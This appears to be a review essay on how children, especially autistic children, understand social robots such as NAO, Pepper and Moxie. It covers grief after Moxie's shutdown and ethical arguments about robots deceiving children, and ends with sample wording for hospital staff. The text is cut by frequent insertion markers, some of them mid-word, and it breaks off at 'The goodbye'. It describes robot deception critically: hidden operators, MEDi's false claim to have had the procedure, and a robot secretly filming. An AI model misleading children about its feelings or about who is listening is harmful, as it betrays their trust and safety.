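The autistic children answered yes to more questions on average (4.35 compared with 3.10), though this could be chance (p = 0.07). Only one question, whether Naonao would grow up, had a p-value below 0.05, and one such result among eight questions is not very surprising. None of the questions was about hearing or understanding, but the answers give no sign that autistic children are less willing to attribute feelings to a robot.

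Autistic children who described Naonao as more humanlike were less likely to learn to distrust it (r = −0.46, p = 0.04). Zhang and colleagues suggest that these children had the same difficulties with Naonao that they have with people, while those who saw it as a toy only had to notice that its cup was always empty. If so, an autistic child who thinks of a robot as a person may be slower to notice when it is wrong, including when it has misheard them.

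With only 20 children, though, the true correlation could be anywhere from almost zero to about −0.75. Some children may also go along with whoever is speaking. They would follow the robot's pointing and then say yes to the experimenter's questions, which would produce the same correlation even if their view of the robot had no effect on their trust. The questions came after the games, so the children's experience of the robot could have shaped their answers.

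The researchers found no significant correlation among the non-autistic children (r = −0.31) and conclude that the link exists only in autism. But groups of 20 are too small to distinguish two correlations this close. Nearly all the non-autistic children also had almost perfect scores, and with so little variation, any correlation would be hard to detect.

Autistic children learned to distrust the robot more readily than autistic children in an earlier study had learned to distrust a person. The children ignored the misleading advice in 7.7 of 10 rounds with the robot and 6.2 with the person, but the difference was clear only in the first three rounds. This fits the argument that robots are easier for autistic children to read. But the researchers did not assign children to the robot or the person at random, and those who played with the robot were about half a year older.

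Zhang and colleagues propose telling autistic children that an experimenter controls the robot and that it has no thoughts or feelings, which might help them learn from it. Nobody seems to have tested this.

### Questions that are hard to answer

*Autistic Children's Mental Model of an Humanoid Robot* (Gena, Mattutino and colleagues, 2022) draws on what four autistic children, aged 11 to 13, said and asked during five weekly sessions with the robot Pepper, rather than on interviews. In a flat in Italy, therapists and Pepper helped the children practise conversation and everyday tasks such as making a snack.

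The researchers sorted the questions and remarks into six groups: Pepper's personal life, preferences, knowledge, skills, intentions, and body and hardware. The children wanted to know what Pepper ate, who its parents were and whether it liked going to school. They also asked about its motherboard, whether it knew about Shintoism, and whether it wanted to conquer the world. Like the English schoolchildren who questioned Zeno, they combined biological and mechanical ideas, for example by suggesting that Pepper's fan might tire it.

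Gena and colleagues take these questions as signs that the children attributed a biological and social life to Pepper. Some of the questions may have been jokes, or tests of what Pepper would say. One child also complained that Pepper had promised things and must keep its promises. This is stronger evidence, because the complaint makes sense only if the child thought Pepper was obliged to do what it had said.

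Pepper often didn't understand the questions or had no answer, which made the children tense. Gena and colleagues propose giving it a richer personality, to steer children towards topics it can handle and to provide excuses for its failures. That might make the sessions smoother, but it would also hide from the children how little Pepper understands.

McGregor and colleagues had to plan for some children who, unlike these four, couldn't put their questions into words. They interviewed 14 parents. Ten of the parents' autistic children, aged 6 to 11, then met a NAO robot called Russell. Before the visit, each family got a storyboard explaining what would happen. Three other children decided not to take part, two of them after arriving at the laboratory.

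Russell woke up, sang and danced, and then led a game, a breathing exercise or a question-and-answer session that the child's parent had chosen. At the end, the children could touch the robot while it appeared to be switched off. They then answered three questions on a five-point scale by speaking, pointing, or nodding and shaking their heads. On average, they rated Russell 4.1 for being friendly, 4.1 for being happy, and 4.6 for how happy they would be to play with it again.

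Some children found the questions difficult. When asked whether Russell was friendly, one child said, "I don't know what that means." Another said, "I can't really tell if he's happy." The researcher explained, and every child then chose an answer.

The second child's reply was arguably the most accurate one possible, since NAO has no facial expressions and only its programmed words and movements could suggest a mood. But the scale had no option for that reply, so the average of 4.1 doesn't show the child's doubt. The same could happen with the question "Does it understand you?", for which "I can't tell" is often the right answer.

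Another child noticed that Russell's gaze followed them around and found it "a little bit creepy". Designers use this behaviour to make a robot seem attentive, and here it apparently did.

### Children who speak little

A bigger problem is that verbal measures leave out many of the children who receive robot therapy. Szymona and colleagues report that at least 30% of autistic pupils with low measured ability do not speak. In the Kazakhstan study, 11 of the 16 children were non-verbal. The autistic children in the Chinese experiments had average IQs, and every child in the familiarisation study could use at least short phrases. Researchers therefore know little about autistic children's beliefs, and most of what they know comes from the children who find interviews easiest.

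Even children who can speak may say much less when a parent is present. The five verbal children in the Kazakhstan study spoke about 51 words per session when their parents were absent and 15 when their parents were present, perhaps because the parents spoke for them. An interviewer who lets a parent stay, which a frightened child may need, could get fewer answers.

The games in China suggest some alternatives. A child can answer without speaking by pointing to the box or the bag, choosing a picture or picking a cup, though most of these tasks still require the child to understand a spoken question. Researchers could also make the robot fall silent and see whether the child repeats a sound, moves closer or taps the robot. Any of these responses would suggest that the child expects the robot to detect something.

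Many autistic children listen without looking at the speaker, so gaze is a poor guide to whether they are engaged. Touch can also be hard to interpret. In a study in Kazakhstan, the robot NAO recited its IP address whenever a child pressed the button on its chest. Children with severe autism pressed it a little more often when a parent was there. Amirova and colleagues suggest that these children might have been communicating through touch, but they may equally have enjoyed getting the same answer every time.

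### What parents saw

Amirova and colleagues ran up to ten sessions of about 15 minutes with each child. A therapist sat with the child, and a researcher behind a folding screen controlled NAO. Afterwards, ten parents gave full interviews.

Most parents compared the robot to a toy or an animal. One father said his son was happy, as if he had seen something new or "wanted to play with a little kid or a toy". One parent called NAO "iron man" and another called it a machine. It isn't always clear whether these comparisons describe the child's view or the parent's. The researchers attribute the toy comparisons to how parents saw the robot, and suggest its small size was the reason.

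Some parents described what their children did, which is more useful. One boy watched NAO attentively, which his mother said he rarely did with other people. Another "started to make contact and listened to it", though this doesn't show that he thought the robot was listening to him. A third boy asked where the robot slept and whether a second robot was its older or younger brother. He seems to have given it a family, as three-quarters of the children in China did.

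One girl was afraid of NAO at the first meeting, and her mother said afterwards that she "still is", so repeated contact doesn't reassure every child. She may have thought the robot might want to hurt her, or she may have disliked its noise and sudden movements, as some children dislike vacuum cleaners. The researchers also describe a child who was scared and unwilling after their mother pushed them to interact with NAO at the first session, but don't say whether this was the same child.

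### When a companion robot stops working

Amirova and colleagues cite an earlier study in which families worried that a child might feel abandoned if therapy with a robot ended after a long time. One child in Kazakhstan looked for NAO every day, but the interviews don't cover how the children reacted to its absence after the sessions ended.

The best-known loss was Moxie, a home robot about 35 cm tall with large green eyes. According to Gizmodo, its maker, Embodied, marketed it to children aged 5 to 10 as a trusted companion with whom they could discuss their interests and emotions. heise online's *Networked children's robot Moxie AI dies because company is bankrupt* reports that Embodied designed it especially for children with social and emotional difficulties. Popular Science's *I love you… goodbye* explains that it cost $799 and used a language model to hold open-ended conversations.

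In 2024, Embodied announced that it was closing after an investor withdrew. Its robot, Moxie, depended on remote servers that the company could no longer pay for. *What Happens When a Kid's Robot Best Friend Dies?* (Rowlands, 2026) quotes Sara Harrison's account of the consequences, published in MIT Technology Review in August 2026. One child wailed in a video, "I don't want her to leave." One parent wrote that their autistic child was devastated, and another hoped that Embodied would allow a couple of days to say goodbye.

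The shutdown was probably hard for children to understand, because the robot's body would still be there and undamaged, but the software that processed their words had always run somewhere else. An autistic child who relied on Moxie as part of a routine also lost, at short notice, the predictability that made such robots appealing.

Parents largely determined what children heard about the shutdown. Embodied sent a letter to help parents explain it, and AppleInsider reproduced a post by a father who had to break the news to his daughter and wrote that it felt to a child like a death in the family. In *Rip Moxie*, Cagiltay, Jonas and colleagues (2026) studied the company's announcements and users' reactions online and found that Embodied provided no structured way to say goodbye, which left parents with the emotional and technical work. The company offered OpenMoxie as a remedy, but Yang, Ma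 and colleagues (2025) say in *I Don't Want You to Die* that it came at the last minute and required too much technical skill.

*Does Siri Have a Soul?* (2020) reports that Jibo, an earlier home robot, itself told its owners that its servers would soon be turned off, added, "I want to say I've really enjoyed our time together," and did a last dance. The explanation about the servers was truthful, but the farewell invited owners to think they were losing someone who had feelings about them.

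The evidence that Moxie's closure harmed children is thin. Yang and colleagues found 11 separate videos about the shutdown on social media. They chose four that showed children in distress and played them to 72 American adults, who most often held the company responsible. They write that such losses are far more traumatic for children than for adults, but they did not study any children directly, and their results don't show how the children in the videos were a month later.

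Moxie had reached tens of thousands of families, and 11 videos can't show how many of their children were upset. Parents may be more likely to film a dramatic reaction, but some would never post a video of their child crying. It is also unknown whether autistic children suffered more than others, or lost any of the skills they had practised with Moxie.

Most research on grief for machines concerns other users. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) analysed posts in five online communities for people with AI companions, and *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (2026) describes users' grief as comparable to bereavement. Shah and Murphy-Reuter (2026) say in *What we still don't know about AI and children's relationships* that data on children are scarce.

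The distress in the videos was real, but it doesn't show that the children thought Moxie understood them or cared, since children also grieve for lost teddy bears. Yang and colleagues cite research on people who publicly mourned discontinued robots while fully accepting that they were artificial. In another study they cite, 18 of 19 families kept a reading robot after their children had outgrown it, and continued to charge it and put it on display.

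A child's beliefs about the robot may still affect what its loss means to them. Andrew, the four-year-old whose storytelling robot failed to recognise his speech, decided it didn't want to talk to him. A child who thinks Moxie cares could conclude the same when it stops answering, unless somebody explains that the company has turned off its servers.

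## Whether encouraging the belief is deception

A seven-year-old girl who is frightened of a blood test might tell a NAO robot that she hates needles. The robot might nod and say, "I understand how you feel," without the girl noticing that a child life specialist across the room typed that sentence on a tablet.

A child who believes that Huggable understood her is right that somebody did, but mistaken about who, because a human operator speaks through the robot. Philosophers who write about deceptive robots usually assume that no person is involved in the conversation, so their arguments need some adjusting before they apply to this case.

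### Comfort that rests on a mistake

The strictest argument dates from the philosopher Robert Sparrow's *The March of the Robot Dogs* (2002). Around 2000, Sony was marketing its robot dog AIBO as a companion with "real emotions and instincts", and some researchers hoped that such robots could comfort lonely older people. Sparrow called this hope misguided and unethical.

A real dog is good company partly because it has experiences of its own and can share them with its owner, but the robot dog AIBO has no experiences. Sparrow argues that an owner who feels loved by AIBO must therefore be mistaken about it, perhaps without realising, and that happiness based on such a mistake does little to improve a life. In Sparrow's example, a family connects a bedridden grandparent to a virtual reality machine that convinces the grandparent they are going to dances and skiing. Sparrow expects that few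 people would find this acceptable, even if the grandparent was delighted.

Sparrow adds that people have a weak duty to themselves to see the world accurately. Owners who fool themselves about a robot are mostly being foolish. But anyone who gives a person a robot hoping, intending or foreseeing that the person will treat it like a real pet wrongs that person.

The duty to see the world accurately is hard to apply to a seven-year-old, who is still learning what the world is like. It makes more sense to say that the adults around her should help her learn. Sparrow's main objection is to people spending time and energy on a worthless relationship, which applies less to a blood test that takes a few minutes. It would apply more if the girl spent six weeks on a ward and saw NAO every day.

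Sparrow does not object to robots as entertainment, much like a television or a spinning top, so NAO could dance while the nurse looks for a vein. A robot saying "I understand how you feel" is more suspect, because the words are comforting only if they seem to come from somebody who does understand.

Sparrow's argument is weakest where it moves from affection to false belief. Sparrow grants that AIBO's owners know it is a robot, but infers that those who love it as they would a real pet must subconsciously hold a mistaken belief. People cry over characters in novels, though, and it would be odd to say that they subconsciously believe the characters exist. Children also get attached to soft toys and television characters. The girl's fondness for NAO isn't enough to show that her comfort rests on a mistake; somebody would have to find out what she believes.

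### Deceiving without meaning to

The specialist would probably deny deceiving anyone, because they only wanted to calm a frightened child, and some philosophers would agree. Sorell and Draper argued in 2017 that deception requires intentionally creating a false belief, and that in robotics it is wrong only when the deceiver manipulates the other person for their own ends.

Amanda and Noel Sharkey, in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!* (2020), reject both conditions. They focus on whoever ends up with the false belief. Birds avoid the viceroy butterfly because it looks like the monarch, which they know is inedible, though nobody intended to deceive them. Some care homes give people with dementia baby dolls that were made as toys, but many residents take them for real babies, try to feed them and even give up their own beds for them. The Sharkeys argue that a robot likewise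 deceives a child who comes to believe that it understands or cares, whatever its designers intended.

This is partly a dispute about whether to keep the word "deceive" for people who intend to mislead, in which case butterflies mislead birds but don't deceive them. The Sharkeys' point about responsibility applies whichever word we use. They hold that developers, programmers and sellers bear some of the blame for a harmful deception they should have foreseen. The same reasoning applies to the specialist, because anyone who makes a robot say "I understand" to seven-year-olds should expect some of them to believe it.

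On this account, the same sentence can deceive one child and not another. If the girl thinks of NAO as a puppet and guesses that a grown-up is doing the voice, nobody has deceived her. So the specialist can't tell whether a sentence will deceive a child just by reading it on the tablet.

Sharkey and Sharkey would judge each deception by its likely effects rather than treat all deception as wrong. They worry that a child who thinks a robot cares may confide in it unwisely, or come to prefer a robot that always agrees over friends who sometimes disagree. They also worry that people who overestimate what a robot understands may rely on it for things it can't do.

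The Sharkeys acknowledge that the evidence for the first worry is indirect, since nobody could ethically leave children with only robots for company to see what happens. They cite research on Romanian orphanages and on infant monkeys raised with artificial mothers made of wire or cloth. Those studies show how badly the young do without care from their own kind, but we can learn very little from them about a girl who talks to NAO for ten minutes with her father next to her.

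The second worry fits her case better. Suppose the next day NAO runs a fixed script with nobody at the controls. The girl tells it she feels sick and waits, with good reason, because it understood everything she said the day before. The specialist's kindness has made her more likely to rely on a robot that can't help her. Sorell and Draper's conditions would not cover this harm, since the specialist neither intended it nor gained from it.

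### Lacking a feeling and hiding a listener

Danaher, in *Robot Betrayal*, sorts robot deception by what the misleading signal is about. Each kind could come up during the blood test.

| Kind of deception | What the signal misleads somebody about | What NAO might say to the girl |
|---|---|---|
| External state | The outside world | "It won't hurt a bit" |
| Superficial state | A capacity or inner state that the robot lacks | "I understand how you feel" |
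| Hidden state | A capacity that the robot has | "This is just between you and me", while the specialist hears every word |

Using a robot to deceive a child about something other than the robot itself raises no new ethical question. If it would be wrong for a nurse to say that the needle won't hurt, it is also wrong to have NAO say it.

Superficial state deception is what bothers Sparrow and the Sharkeys most, but Danaher argues that it usually isn't deception at all. The argument rests on a theory that Danaher calls ethical behaviourism, which concerns what counts as good evidence and leaves open what minds are made of. People can't look inside a partner's mind to check that their love is real, so they have to judge by what the partner says and does. Biology doesn't override this evidence, since nobody dismisses the feelings of people who have much less brain tissue than usual but behave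 normally. Danaher concludes that if a robot consistently acts as though it cares, people should treat the care as genuine.

One signal is not enough, though. Painted eyes are no reason to think that a robot can see. Danaher would ask whether it can describe someone's clothes or follow them round the room with its gaze. The behaviour has to be reasonably complete and consistent.

NAO does very well on this test while the specialist is typing. The girl can say anything she likes and get a sensible answer, so she would have excellent grounds for believing that NAO understands her. She would be wrong, because the answers come from the specialist. Under ethical behaviourism, good evidence can still mislead, but the theory gives her no way to spot the mistake while the specialist stays out of sight. When the specialist stops typing, NAO stops making sense, so by Danaher's own standard its understanding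 is convincing over five minutes but inconsistent over a week.

Danaher considers hidden state deception the worst kind. The standard example is a robot that turns its eyes away, as if to give someone privacy, but goes on filming through another camera. To explain why this is so bad, Danaher borrows an account of betrayal from the philosopher Avishai Margalit. Buyers and sellers owe each other fairly little, but friends and relatives share a history and a sense of belonging, and they owe each other loyalty. Betrayal gives a person reason to rethink what the whole relationship meant. Companies sell some robots as friends, so a robot that uses its friendliness to gather information for somebody else betrays its user in this sense.

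Danaher points out that the betrayal is special only if the robot's friendliness mattered in the first place. Anyone who thinks it was fake all along will struggle to explain why secret filming by a robot is worse than by a phone.

Danaher may be conceding too much. A con man's victim can feel betrayed by someone who was never a friend, because the victim trusted him and acted on that trust. The girl would likewise have told NAO things because she trusted it, whether or not it was capable of friendship. So one can agree that concealment is worse without accepting ethical behaviourism.

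In *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025), Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues, computer scientists and lawyers at the University of Manitoba, examine whether people can give informed consent to dealing with social robots. They agree that hidden state deception is probably the kind most likely to harm a child. But they argue that superficial state deception may matter more for children than it does in general, because over many sessions a child may come to believe they are forming a real relationship with the robot, though it is incapable of one.

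Their evidence for this is weak. They base the point mainly on a study in which one autistic child spent about 15 minutes with NAO. The researchers who ran it mentioned permanent attachment as a risk, but one short session can't show whether it happens. The claim is better read as a plausible prediction about the girl who sees NAO every day for six weeks.

Berzuk and colleagues also misread Danaher's argument. They think he is unworried by superficial signals because overestimating a robot at worst makes people too cautious, and they reply that it can also make people too trusting. That is true, but it doesn't answer his argument, which is about what counts as evidence of a mind. A better objection is that a frightened seven-year-old isn't going to check whether NAO's behaviour is complete and consistent. Danaher accepts that people jump to conclusions about robots and that somebody could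 take advantage of this, and young children are presumably easier to take advantage of than most people.

### The person behind the robot

Danaher suggests asking whose motives a deceptive robot's signals serve, and calls this the Cyrano de Bergerac question. In Edmond Rostand's play, Cyrano writes love letters on behalf of the better-looking Christian, and Roxane falls in love with their writer, believing he is Christian. A robot may likewise have someone behind it whose motives are kind or malicious.

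The specialist is clearly kind, but kindness may not prevent harm. Cyrano loved Roxane, and his love did her little good because she learned too late that he had written the letters. The girl could give NAO the trust and gratitude that the specialist earned. The next time she is frightened, she may ask for the robot, even though the specialist who actually comforted her is down the corridor and can do so without it.

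Hiding the specialist also looks like hidden state deception, because NAO can pass everything the girl says to an adult and she doesn't know it. Danaher is strictest about concealment that works against the robot's user. Calming the girl down doesn't work against her, but telling her father something she wanted only NAO to know might well. The studies of bullying suggested that some children talk to robots because they expect no person to find out. If she is one of them, she agreed to speak on a condition that isn't met, because the specialist is listening.

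When a specialist is operating NAO, "I understand how you feel" is close to true as a message from one person to another through a machine. But the specialist's presence also makes it false that only NAO is listening.

If a hospital replaces the specialist with a language model, nobody is left to make the sentence nearly true. Nobody the girl is talking to cares about her fear of needles, and philosophers disagree about whether the model understands it. The complaint about a secret listener disappears, unless the hospital or a company keeps the transcript, but Sparrow's objection then applies in full.

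Researchers who hide an operator can tell the children afterwards, but a hospital that uses NAO has no natural point at which to explain. The girl in Calgary who helped to program MEDi still talked to it and expected it to answer, so staff who worry that a visible operator would spoil the effect may be wrong. One child isn't much evidence, but her case puts some of the burden of proof on those who say the secrecy is necessary.

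### Puppets, soft toys and stage magic

One defence of encouraging the belief is that children's wards are already full of pretence, and a specialist with a robot is no more deceptive than a clown with a glove puppet. Even the critics accept part of this defence. Sparrow thought an interactive baby doll raised much the same questions as ordinary toys. The Sharkeys wrote in 2010 that a puppeteer creates an illusion without doing harm, but they objected to illusions that lure a child into a false relationship with a robot or lead parents to overestimate what it can do.

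In *How to describe and evaluate “deception” phenomena*, Coeckelbergh (2017) would rather stop asking whether robots deceive people. The paper starts from a 1993 article by the software designer Bruce Tognazzini, who compared computer interface designers to stage magicians. A magician plays a character with supernatural powers but doesn't claim to have them outside the theatre, and Tognazzini thought designers should be honest in the same way.

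Coeckelbergh finds this attractive but thinks it divides illusion from reality too neatly. People talking to a robot are taking part in a performance with the designers and the machine, rather than experiencing one real world and one fake one, and they are partly responsible for how it goes. For Coeckelbergh, the question is what story they are acting out and whether it is good for them. Coeckelbergh still suggests that stories of friendship with robots might be fine for adults but not for young children, and that machines so far perform love and friendship badly.

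In Coeckelbergh's approach, the girl, NAO, the nurse and the specialist are all performers in the blood test. This helpfully draws attention to who has the power. The specialist writes NAO's lines, while the girl can't easily leave and doesn't know who else is performing. But anyone who counts her ignorance as something wrong with the scene is making the ordinary complaint that she is being deceived.

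Coeckelbergh also assumes that people generally know they are watching a show. Sharkey and Sharkey reply that this holds for an audience with a reasonable knowledge of robotics, but is less likely to hold for the very young. The Seattle experiment supports them. If most of the older children who met Robovie didn't realise that a person was controlling it, the seven-year-old probably hasn't realised that someone is controlling NAO.

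Pretend play similarly requires that the child can step out of it. A girl who makes her teddy talk can change what it feels, or put it down and tell her mother that it's only a game. With a glove puppet, she can look up and speak to the puppeteer. She can't step out of her conversation with NAO in this way if she doesn't know that a person is controlling it.

Whether the pretence becomes deception depends on how the specialist typing NAO's replies handles the child's questions. She might ask, "Is somebody making you talk?" Typing "no" would be a lie, because she has just tried to leave the game. The specialist could look up and wave instead, and she could carry on playing if she wanted to. She might also ask NAO whether the needle will hurt. She means that question seriously even if she is asking a puppet, and it needs a serious answer.

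### How much the robot claims to be

Most people would see a difference between a robot that nods and one that says it will be sad if a child misses her medicine. *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* (Babel, Saunderson and Rismani, 2026) proposes a scale for such differences. A machine's level depends on whether it claims to be humanlike, to have agency (acting by itself towards a goal) and to have selfhood (a lasting identity with feelings or desires). Each level adds to the one below it.

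| Level | What the machine claims | Example | When they would allow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing humanlike | A silent robot vacuum cleaner | Cleaning, deliveries, search and rescue |
| 1 | Humanlike features, with reminders that it is a machine | "Remember, I am just a robot" | Most uses |
| 2 | Agency as well, without correcting the user | "I believe in you! Keep going!" | With a strong reason, such as better learning |
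| 3 | Selfhood as well | "I'll be very upset if you don't" take your medication | Rare cases where a life may depend on it |

They would require explicit consent from the user or a guardian at every level, preferably through a conversation with examples of what the machine might do. A machine can also return to a lower level. For example, a vacuum cleaner that says it loves vacuuming returns to Level 1 if it then adds that it is a robot and can't really love things.

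NAO's body and its nod put it at Level 1 or above, and the word "I", with no correction, takes it to Level 2. The rest of the sentence is harder to place. Babel and colleagues list empathy among the things a machine claiming selfhood might claim to have, which points to Level 3, but they put "I believe in you!" at Level 2, and believing in somebody also sounds like a state of mind. Level 3 seems right for the girl, because the sentence comforts her only if she hears sympathy in it. A routine blood test is not a matter of life and death, so by their standard NAO shouldn't say it. "Lots of children are scared of needles" would be true and would claim much less.

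The scale does not account for a hidden operator. Babel and colleagues apply it to an earlier experiment in which a person secretly controlled a Pepper robot, and they place Pepper at Level 2 because of its script. In the girl's case, the specialist could type, "Remember, I am just a robot," and NAO would drop to Level 1, even though the girl would then be even more mistaken about who was listening. An honest correction would be something like "a grown-up is helping me talk".

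Legal disclosure rules have the same gap. Babel and colleagues think that Level 3 machines may conflict with the European Union's AI Act, which requires people to know when they are dealing with AI, whereas the girl's problem is that she doesn't know she is dealing with a person.

The levels also describe what a machine claims, which may differ from what a child believes. Some children will give a vacuum cleaner a name and worry about its feelings. One correction may also have less effect than the repeated corrections in the Dutch schools. Babel and colleagues recognise a related difficulty, which they call "Santa Claus AI". If a Level 2 machine helps a child partly because the child thinks of it as a person, somebody has to decide when and how to tell the child that it isn't one.

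### What adults may tell a frightened child

Long before they had robots, staff on children's wards had to decide how truthful to be. A nurse might call numbing cream "magic". The child may believe in the magic, but she is relying on the cream to numb her skin, and it will. Telling her "It won't hurt" is different, because she relies on that claim and finds out within seconds that it was false, which gives her a reason to doubt the next nurse.

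"I understand how you feel" falls somewhere between the two. During the blood test the girl is relying on being understood, and the specialist does understand her. She is let down only if she turns to NAO on a day when nobody is operating it. This becomes more likely the longer she stays in hospital, which makes the sentence less like magic cream.

A kind motive doesn't settle the matter. Sharkey and Sharkey take several examples of well-meant deception from the philosopher Sissela Bok, including placebos, white lies and lies to the sick and dying. Lies of that last kind are now uncommon, but the people who told them often meant to protect the patient, just as the specialist means to protect the girl.

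The placebo is probably the closest comparison. A doctor who gives a patient an inert pill and lets them think it is a drug is relying on that belief to make them feel better. The staff are doing something similar if NAO calms the girl only because she thinks it cares about her, but not if it is only distracting her from the needle. The hospital studies don't show whether the calming effect comes from the belief or the distraction.

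Paediatric staff also explain what is about to happen in terms a child can follow and ask for her own agreement, known as assent. Legal permission comes from a parent or guardian. Berzuk and colleagues doubt that even adults can give fully informed consent to a social robot. Consent requires people to take in information, but a robot can trigger social responses even in someone who knows what it is, as NAO seems to have done with the Dutch pupils. Parents may also have little real choice, because companies often offer take-it-or-leave-it terms.

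Assent is a lower standard, and how much the girl needs to know depends on what she is agreeing to. She needs to know almost nothing about NAO to watch it dance, but before she tells it what frightens her, she needs to know that a person will hear. Her father's signature doesn't meet this requirement, because he can agree to the robot without her knowing who is listening. The same is true of the guardian's consent that Babel and colleagues ask for.

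### Causing, exploiting and failing to correct

Someone who accuses the hospital of deceiving the girl could mean that staff caused her false belief, exploited it, or failed to correct it, and each accusation needs different evidence.

If a child thinks that NAO understands or cares because of what it said or did, staff caused that belief. To show this, researchers have to compare children who hear a robot claim to understand or care with children who don't, and ask both groups what they believe. The Chicago experiment did this for feelings and found an effect. Nobody seems to have tested "I understand how you feel", or run such an experiment with patients. The storytelling study suggests only that well-timed nods make a robot look attentive.

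Staff can exploit a belief they did nothing to create. A film may have convinced the girl that robots have feelings before she arrived. The staff are exploiting that belief only if her comfort depends on it and they are counting on it. A trial with informed and uninformed patients could test the first condition, and asking the staff could help establish the second. A specialist who keeps the tablet out of sight because "it won't work if she knows" is trying to use the girl's belief, even if NAO would have worked anyway.

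Failing to correct a mistaken belief is the mildest accusation and covers the most people, including a nurse who never touches the tablet. It requires evidence that the girl holds the belief, that somebody could reasonably have noticed, and that a correction would work without harming her more than the mistake does. The Dutch experiments suggest that explanations work on healthy children, at least on the day. It is not known whether the effect lasts or whether explanations work on a frightened patient.

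How much a correction matters also depends on what the child is mistaken about. An adult can reasonably let her go on believing that NAO likes her jokes. But if she thinks it will fetch someone when she feels sick, the nurse has to correct her, however fond of the robot she is.

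## What to tell children, parents and staff

A nurse who corrects a child's belief about a robot needs an explanation that the child can understand and that is true of the robot in use that day. Experiments support explaining a robot's limits and showing who controls it, though nearly all tested healthy children. Advice on bringing a robot into a room, and on what to do when it breaks, comes from professional experience, much of it at one hospital in Calgary. Advice on how to handle secrets and goodbyes is based mostly on ethical argument.

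Nobody has tested the sample wording in this section with children. "Working alone" means the robot recognises speech, answers with a language model and saves transcripts that staff can read later. "With an operator" means a child life specialist, here called Sam, is nearby, hears the child and chooses the robot's words. A robot that only plays a script needs different wording because it doesn't process what the child says.

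### The introduction

*Implementation of a Humanoid Robot as an Innovative Approach* (Beran, Reynolds Pearson and Lashewicz, 2021) describes an autistic boy in Calgary who would not walk into the dental clinic. On a later visit, a specialist showed him a picture of the robot MEDi in the waiting room and asked whether he would like to meet it. He walked in, and staff let him touch and lift the robot. He then sat in the dentist's chair holding it while an assistant moved the chair up and down. This one case doesn't prove that the picture helped, but a picture costs almost nothing and lets children say no before they meet the robot.

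MEDi greets children by name, which one specialist said produces "shock and awe". This is harmless if somebody explains how MEDi got their names. MEDi also tells children that it has had the same procedure, to make the procedure seem normal. That claim is false, and "lots of children here have had this done" would reassure a child in much the same way.

Experiments give some guidance on explaining the robot to children of different ages. In one, children aged six and under saw a robot as more machine-like after watching an adult press its button, so it makes sense to show a four-year-old the tablet that controls the robot. Verbal explanations worked well with children aged eight and nine.

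Children can also learn to correct the robot. In the bullying interviews in Mississippi, Henkel and colleagues borrowed a routine from interviews with child witnesses. The interviewer, human or robot, asked the child to name the interviewer's dog, so that the child could practise saying "I don't know", and then asked what the child would say if the interviewer wrongly called them a four-year-old boy. This routine is more important with a robot that mishears people than with a human interviewer, though nobody has tested whether it makes children more willing to correct a robot.

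| An adult says (illustrative) | Robot working alone | Robot with an operator |
|---|---|---|
| To a four-year-old | "This is Nao. It's a machine that talks. If something hurts, tell me, because Nao can't help with that." | "This is Nao. Sam makes it talk, like a puppet. Look, Sam has the buttons! Sam can hear you." |
| To a ten-year-old | "A computer program decides what Nao says. It gets words wrong, so correct it. It can sound kind, but it won't think about you later. It saves what you say, and staff can read it." | "Sam hears you and types Nao's answers. If you say something that means you aren't safe, Sam has to tell someone who can help." |

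"It won't think about you later" is safer than "it doesn't understand anything", which philosophers dispute when the robot runs on a language model.

### "Can you hear me?"

If a child asks whether the robot is listening, a plain "yes" may be true only in the sense that a microphone is picking up the child's voice. The answer should cover at least whether a person or a machine is receiving the sound, and whether the words are understood.

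| The robot says (illustrative) | Robot working alone | Robot with an operator |
|---|---|---|
| To a four-year-old | "Yes, I can hear your voice. Sometimes I get the words wrong." | "Yes. Sam can hear you, and Sam helps me talk." |
| To a ten-year-old | "My microphone picks up your voice, and a program turns it into words. Ask me what I think you said, and you can check." | "Sam can hear you and is choosing my words. You can talk to Sam instead if you like." |

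The shorter answers for four-year-olds are a cautious guess based on an experiment with pictures of robots. Children in that experiment clearly separated a robot's cleverness from its kindness only from about age seven. The answer for the ten-year-old includes a test in which the robot repeats a sentence. If the robot gets it wrong, the child learns more about its hearing than an adult could easily explain.

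None of these answers covers whether the robot cares about the child. If a child asks, the adult can say that the robot doesn't worry about them, but Sam or the nurse does.

### When the robot doesn't answer

In Calgary, specialists could joke about a breakdown between procedures. One described laughing and telling the child that MEDi was in the hospital too and was "a little hurt right now". A breakdown during a procedure is worse, because the child suddenly loses the distraction and the specialist has to ask them "frantically" to wait. Beran and colleagues report that specialists seemed more confident using MEDi once they had another activity planned in case it failed. Planning a backup activity is the best-supported advice on failures, though it rests on professional experience at one hospital.

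The joke is ethically questionable because a child recovering from an operation may take "hurt" literally and worry about an injured friend. Silence can be worse, because a child may mistake it for a lack of interest, as Andrew did with his storytelling robot. Staff should therefore tell the child that the fault is the machine's and offer someone else to talk to.

| An adult says (illustrative) | Robot working alone | Robot with an operator |
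|---|---|---|
| To a four-year-old | "The machine didn't get your words. You did nothing wrong. Tell me instead." | "Nao has stopped working. Sam is still here. Shall we blow bubbles?" |
| To a ten-year-old | "The program misheard you. It does that to lots of people. You can try again, or we can do something else." | "The tablet has lost its connection to Nao. Sam is coming over so you can carry on talking." |

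### When a child says that someone is hurting them

No experiment has tested what a robot should say when a child reports being hit. The best model is how researchers supervised sensitive interviews. In Mississippi, a researcher watched each interview. If a child was uneasy about being alone with the interviewer, the researcher offered to leave the door ajar, and stayed in the room if that wasn't enough.

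Some children will assume that a robot keeps secrets, as about a fifth of those who met one in Mississippi did. Staff should explain the limits of privacy before the conversation starts, because a child can't take back what they have already said.

| The robot says (illustrative) | Robot working alone | Robot with an operator |
|---|---|---|
| To a four-year-old | "I'm a machine, and I can't help with that. A nurse can. Press the red button." | "Thank you for telling us. Sam heard you and is coming to sit with you." |
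| To a ten-year-old | "You were right to say that, but I'm a program, and a person may not read this for days. Please press your call button and tell a nurse now." | "Sam heard that and is coming to see you. Sam can't keep it secret, but will explain who needs to know." |

The wording sends the child to a nurse because the person hurting them could be a parent. It also stops the conversation, because a question from a language model such as "Was it your dad?" could suggest an answer to the child.

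A four-year-old might not press a button just because a robot asks, so there is a strong ethical case for keeping an adult within earshot whenever a child that young talks to a robot working alone. Operators should also know, before a session begins, whom to tell if a child says they are being hit. The Calgary specialists suggested that volunteers could run MEDi as a distraction, so a volunteer could be the first adult to hear this.

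### The goodbye

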